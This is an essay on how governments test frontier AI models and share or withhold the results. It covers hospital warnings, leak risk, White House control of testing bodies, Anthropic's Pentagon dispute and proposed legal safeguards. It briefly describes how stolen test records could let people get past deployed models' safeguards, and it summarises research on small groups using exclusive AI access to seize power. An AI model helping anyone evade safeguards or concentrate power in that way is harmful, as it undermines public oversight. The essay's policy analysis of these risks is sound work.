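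Even a well-staffed body can fail to prevent harm if no one acts on its test results. In May 2026 Anneliese Dodds, a British MP, complained that the AI Security Institute's work before release had not stopped xAI's Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images. According to Westminster Brief, the minister replied that many of the images were already illegal and that the government would enforce the law. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology writes that the compulsory evaluations in OpenAI's plan would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to meet its deadlines. She adds that there is no accepted way yet to measure loss of control or self-improving AI, so extra staff would have to invent some tests before running them.

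### The wrong desk, or none

Suppose a new model can break into the record system that many American hospitals use. California's Office of Emergency Services might read about this ability in a quarterly summary, the NSA might discover it in a classified test, and CAISI might discover it in an unclassified one. Most of the federal officials who would warn the hospitals work at CISA, and they might not hear from any of the three.

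California's SB 53 is part of the problem because its clause on sharing reports leaves out the quarterly summaries. Before passing on a report that the clause does cover, the office must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, so a cautious lawyer could hold it back for weeks. The legislature could fix this with a short amendment that adds the summaries to the clause and names the federal agencies that should receive them.

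In Washington, rivalry between agencies has been a bigger obstacle than the law. In June 2026 officials including Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the president's order on frontier models. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* story, reports that some officials thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The White House also had CAISI take down an announcement of its agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI. A White House spokeswoman denied any rift and called the work a "whole-of-government effort".

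Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had both wanted security to count for more in testing, but Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that they also clashed with each other. In July, *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) described an apparent lack of coordination between the civilian and intelligence agencies. A White House official later gave the same problem as the reason for moving three CAISSI officials closer to the president's staff. According to CNA, they were to report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director. On 19 November, days after outages disrupted American air travel and banking, news broke that Cairncross had lost his job, so the arrangement needed a new supervisor within six weeks.

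Failures like this have led to deaths before. In early 2000 the CIA learned that a suspected member of al-Qaeda had an American visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles. It didn't put them on a watchlist until August 2001, and both were among the hijackers of 11 September. The commission that investigated the attacks concluded that the agencies held important pieces of information but nobody was responsible for putting them together.

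President Trump's order of June 2026 provides for a single clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to collect reports of AI-related software flaws and threats. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing budgets and that the Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse in 2027. CISA, which helps run it, has nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025, and the administration has proposed cutting its budget by a further $707 million. The White House budget office, quoted by MeriTalk, says the cut "refocuses CISA on its core mission" and removes waste. Warning hospitals is presumably part of that mission, but a smaller agency will do it more slowly.

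Secrecy rules can also keep a warning from reaching the people who need it. An NSA finding may be classified, and the person who runs a hospital's computers has no security clearance. Khan thinks the difficulty of passing on classified findings may "well dwarf" the difficulty of collecting them. Intelligence agencies have long used a partial remedy called a tear line. Whoever writes a secret report adds a short version underneath that leaves out the sources and methods, so officials can share it more widely. A hospital needs to be told only "Update this product tonight." Preparing the short version mainly takes staff time, but it may be too vague to persuade a hospital to shut down a system that seems to work.

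Sharing with allies used to be easier. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published what they found. Now the NSA runs the most sensitive American tests, and its director decides when developers and researchers may see the results. Washington restored Britain's early access to models in October, but Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is still unclear whether the American testing framework restricts sharing models with foreign governments. A standing agreement would help more than case-by-case permission. It could require, for example, that any flaw in software used by hospitals in both countries be reported to both cyber agencies on the same day. The United States would then depend on its allies' security, as well as its own, to protect that information.

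### Files worth stealing

A government that tests many models accumulates a list of ways to misuse them. The Congressional Research Service warns that storing model details and cyber-threat data together in federal systems makes those systems a target. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the AI Security Institute's tests had identified "a large number of AI model vulnerabilities". Anyone who stole the records of those tests before the companies had fixed the weaknesses would have instructions for getting past the safeguards of models already on sale.

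In one precedent, a secret that the NSA kept for its own use ended up harming patients in Britain, an American ally. The agency knew of a flaw in Microsoft Windows and had a tool, EternalBlue, that exploited it. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April 2017. In May, hackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. The American and British governments later linked the hackers to North Korea. The UK's National Audit Office found that WannaCry disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 National Health Service trusts. Microsoft had issued a fix in March, but many hospitals hadn't installed it.

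Carelessness is a more ordinary danger. CBS News' *Trump nominee to lead nation's cyber agency removed from post* reports that Madhu Gottumukkala uploaded government documents marked "for official use only" to a public version of ChatGPT while he was acting head of CISA. The documents were unclassified and automated alerts caught the uploads, so the harm may have been slight. But CISA is one of the agencies that would handle reports about AI models, and its staff teach others how to protect such files.

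Wider sharing increases the risk of a leak. If each office with a copy of a file has a 2% chance of losing it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of three offices loses it is about 6% (1 − 0.98³). With ten offices, it is about 18%. Telling more agencies about the danger, the remedy in the hospital example, therefore makes a leak more likely if each agency gets the whole file.

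Most agencies don't need the whole file. A health ministry has to know which systems are exposed, but it doesn't need the prompts that made the model attack them. Testers, like embedded evaluators, can leave the weights and the working attacks on the developer's machines, and they can delete the details of a weakness once the developer has fixed it. These precautions cost little money, but they make officials more dependent on the company's records. An investigator checking two years later whether the testers missed something may find that the evidence is gone, or that only the company has it.

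### A review with secret rules

Secrecy also protects officials from scrutiny. The White House still hasn't published the testing framework it finished in August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* points out that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say who took part. The public knows about the review of GPT-6 Astra only because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted the model and found the process "productive".

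Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. But the order says it does not require a licence, and Trump called off an earlier signing because he didn't want to slow innovation. The White House did not respond to CBS News's questions about the secrecy. The label seems fair for the weeks in June when the government restricted Anthropic's models and OpenAI limited a release at its request. It is harder to tell whether the label fits the framework that followed, because outsiders can't read that framework.

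De Mooy accepts that governments should be able to review dangerous models before release, but objects that outsiders can't tell a fair review from favouritism. She writes that about 100 organisations had received early access to restricted models, and that officials had published no criteria for choosing them. No public evidence shows that officials favoured friends of the administration. But a bank that didn't get access can't find out why, and its competitor may already be using the model to find and fix its own weaknesses.

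De Mooy proposes publishing the rules while keeping the tests secret. Export controls have worked this way for decades. The government announced how long an encryption key or how fast a computer had to be before a seller needed a licence, but didn't reveal how it assessed the danger. For AI models, it could announce what kinds of ability trigger a review and how long the review may last. If time ran out, the company could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power. If the decision went against a developer, it would get written reasons and could appeal to another authority. Because a company could aim just below a published trigger, De Mooy treats the trigger only as a first screen, backed by secret tests.

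The order to CAISI to stop publishing removed another check. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to the White House asking it to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that outside researchers build on the results, and that the centre's public tests of the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown American businesses which models to avoid. It is unusual for a senator from the president's party to complain, which suggests that the administration's opponents aren't the only people who want openness.

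### The testing centre and the White House

In November, two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its offices (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*). Critics fear that political appointees could soften an unwelcome finding to please the technology industry. Others told AP that being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI, but said its Super Intelligence Force would ensure continued American leadership for the benefit of the public.

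An informal arrangement is worrying partly because it may leave no record. If a supervisor in the Commerce Department orders a scientist to change a report, there may be a memo that an investigator can request. A suggestion from a White House aide with no official authority over her may never be written down. Still, AP's sources described only a reporting line, and no one has produced a test result that the White House changed.

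Something similar happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2020. Los Angeles Times' *White House installs political operatives at CDC* (2020) reports that the White House sent two appointees with no public health background to the agency's headquarters after a series of leaks. CDC officials said the two were there to keep an eye on the director and the scientists. One of them, Trey Moeller, said that he worked for the director and that the director was fully committed to the science. The officials couldn't say how much the pair had affected the agency's work. Such doubt is itself harmful, because people who suspect interference may ignore an accurate warning.

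### A supplier that refused

Early in 2026 the Pentagon asked Anthropic for unrestricted use of its models. Anthropic refused because it did not want the military to use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, then declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". The Pentagon argued that the armed forces should be able to use a tool for any lawful purpose, without a supplier's veto. That argument has some merit, since a commander can't plan an operation around software whose maker might object partway through.

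But the label normally refers to the danger that an enemy will sabotage a product or spy through it, not to a disagreement over contract terms. Mitchell cites an Axios report that the NSA was using Claude Mythos Preview by April. If that report is right, at least one part of the Pentagon trusted Anthropic's product enough to use it. The department could also have bought from another company without calling Anthropic a threat.

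Nothing public suggests that the Pentagon used confidential test results against Anthropic. But the NSA, which leads classified testing, is part of the Pentagon. A developer that shows the NSA a model's worst behaviour is therefore giving that information to a department that may also be negotiating a contract with the company, or punishing it over one. As long as testing is voluntary, a company in that position may decide to share less.

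### Power from being the only ones who know

Information about AI could also help officials stay in power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. One danger it describes is exclusive access, in which a few people have much more capable systems than anyone else. It recommends that several independent groups have access to the most capable systems, and that AI systems used by governments obey the law even when an official orders them to break it.

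An official who reads that an unreleased model can break into phones can't use it unless the company or an agency gives him access. But the American government is also acquiring the models. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs security agencies to work with companies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. It also requires the systems to operate in accordance with the law, which is the administration's answer to the worry that officials could misuse them. Judges and legislators, though, can't enforce the law against a use they've never heard of. If only the president's staff knew about the phone-hacking model, journalists and opposition politicians would have no reason to protect themselves, and no court would receive a complaint.

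Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told AP that treating model safety as a national security matter favours executive discretion and secrecy. Like the worry about takeovers by company insiders, this worry is a prediction, and there is no public evidence that any official has tried it.

### What each safeguard costs

Congress can give the testing centre a permanent legal basis, but it can't fully protect the director from being dismissed for an unwelcome finding. That limits the reform many critics would start with, a statute making the centre independent so that a president couldn't close it or remove its director for such a finding. In *Seila Law* (2020), the Supreme Court struck down a limit on the president's power to remove the single head of a consumer finance agency. In May 2025 it let President Trump remove members of two labour boards while their lawsuits continued, although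 the law required a good reason.

Senate confirmation is also weak protection. Susan Monarez was the first CDC director to go through it, under a 2023 law, and the White House dismissed her in August 2025, less than a month after she took office. NDTV Profit's *Explained* reports that the White House said she was not "aligned with" the president's agenda, while her lawyers called the dismissal retaliation for her commitment to scientific evidence. A law requiring the centre to publish certain results by a fixed date would probably protect its work better than job security for its director, because suppressing a result would then mean openly breaking the law. But independence would give unelected officials more influence over an important industry and make it harder for the White House to coordinate a quick response in an emergency.

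Limits on how a government may use the information are the best answer to the fear of retaliation, and tax law shows how they can work. In the early 1970s President Nixon's aides gave the tax authorities a list of political opponents to investigate. The commissioner refused, and in 1976 Congress made tax returns confidential, with prison terms for officials who leak them. The president must personally sign any request to see someone's return, and a congressional committee learns of it. Since 1998 it has also been a crime for the president or White House staff to ask for an audit of a particular taxpayer.

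Congress could likewise bar officials from using safety information in contract disputes or to help a company's competitors, and could require a record of every White House request for it. But the same barriers would delay officials' access to the information. Investigators often need a judge's permission to see a tax return, and a similar delay would be dangerous if the safety information described an attack due the next day. The law would need an exception for imminent threats to life, with a later check on whether officials had used the exception honestly.

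Splitting access among the branches of government makes it harder for one group to abuse what it knows. Legislators can be given access, as they already are for covert operations, but a secret briefing may not tell them enough. After such a briefing in July 2003 on the NSA's warrantless surveillance of Americans, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to the vice president that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and couldn't evaluate the programme, because the rules stopped him from consulting his staff. The public didn't learn of the programme until the *New York Times* revealed it in December 2005. A committee that receives reports on AI models would therefore need its own technical staff with security clearances. Ten of them would cost $5 million a year at the rate assumed above, and each would add to the risk of a leak.

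Publishing summaries is the easiest safeguard. De Mooy asks for yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, with prompt notice whenever officials restrict a model. The figures would show whether one company's models always waited longest, but not whether there was a good reason. Publishing this information wouldn't help a hacker. California's emergency office must publish anonymised information on AI safety incidents every year from 2027, so a small agency can evidently do something similar.

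The details of a test are the hardest place to reconcile the secrecy needed to prevent theft with the openness needed to prevent abuse. One solution is to give different people different parts of the result at different times. This might work as follows for the flaw in the hospital record system.

| Recipient | What they see | When |
|---|---|---|
| The developer and the maker of the record system | Full details of the flaw | The same day |
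| CISA, and allies whose hospitals use the system | Which systems are exposed and how to protect them | The same day |
| A legislative committee with cleared technical staff | The test result, who received it and what they did | Within 30 days |
| The public | That a review took place, its length and its outcome; the flaw itself after most hospitals have installed a fix | Every year, or after the fix |

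This arrangement still lets officials decide what is too dangerous to publish, and they may call a finding dangerous when it is only embarrassing. Someone outside their chain of command must be able to compare the published version with the original. De Mooy suggests that agencies which fail to report should have to notify an inspector general or Congress. Inspectors general may not be a reliable last resort, because President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A president cannot dismiss Congress, but a committee led by the president's party may not want to investigate. A 1928 law lets any seven members of the House oversight committee request information from an agency, even if the majority objects. Administrations have disputed whether courts can enforce it, so Congress would have to give the minority a clearer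 right to information in any law on AI reports.
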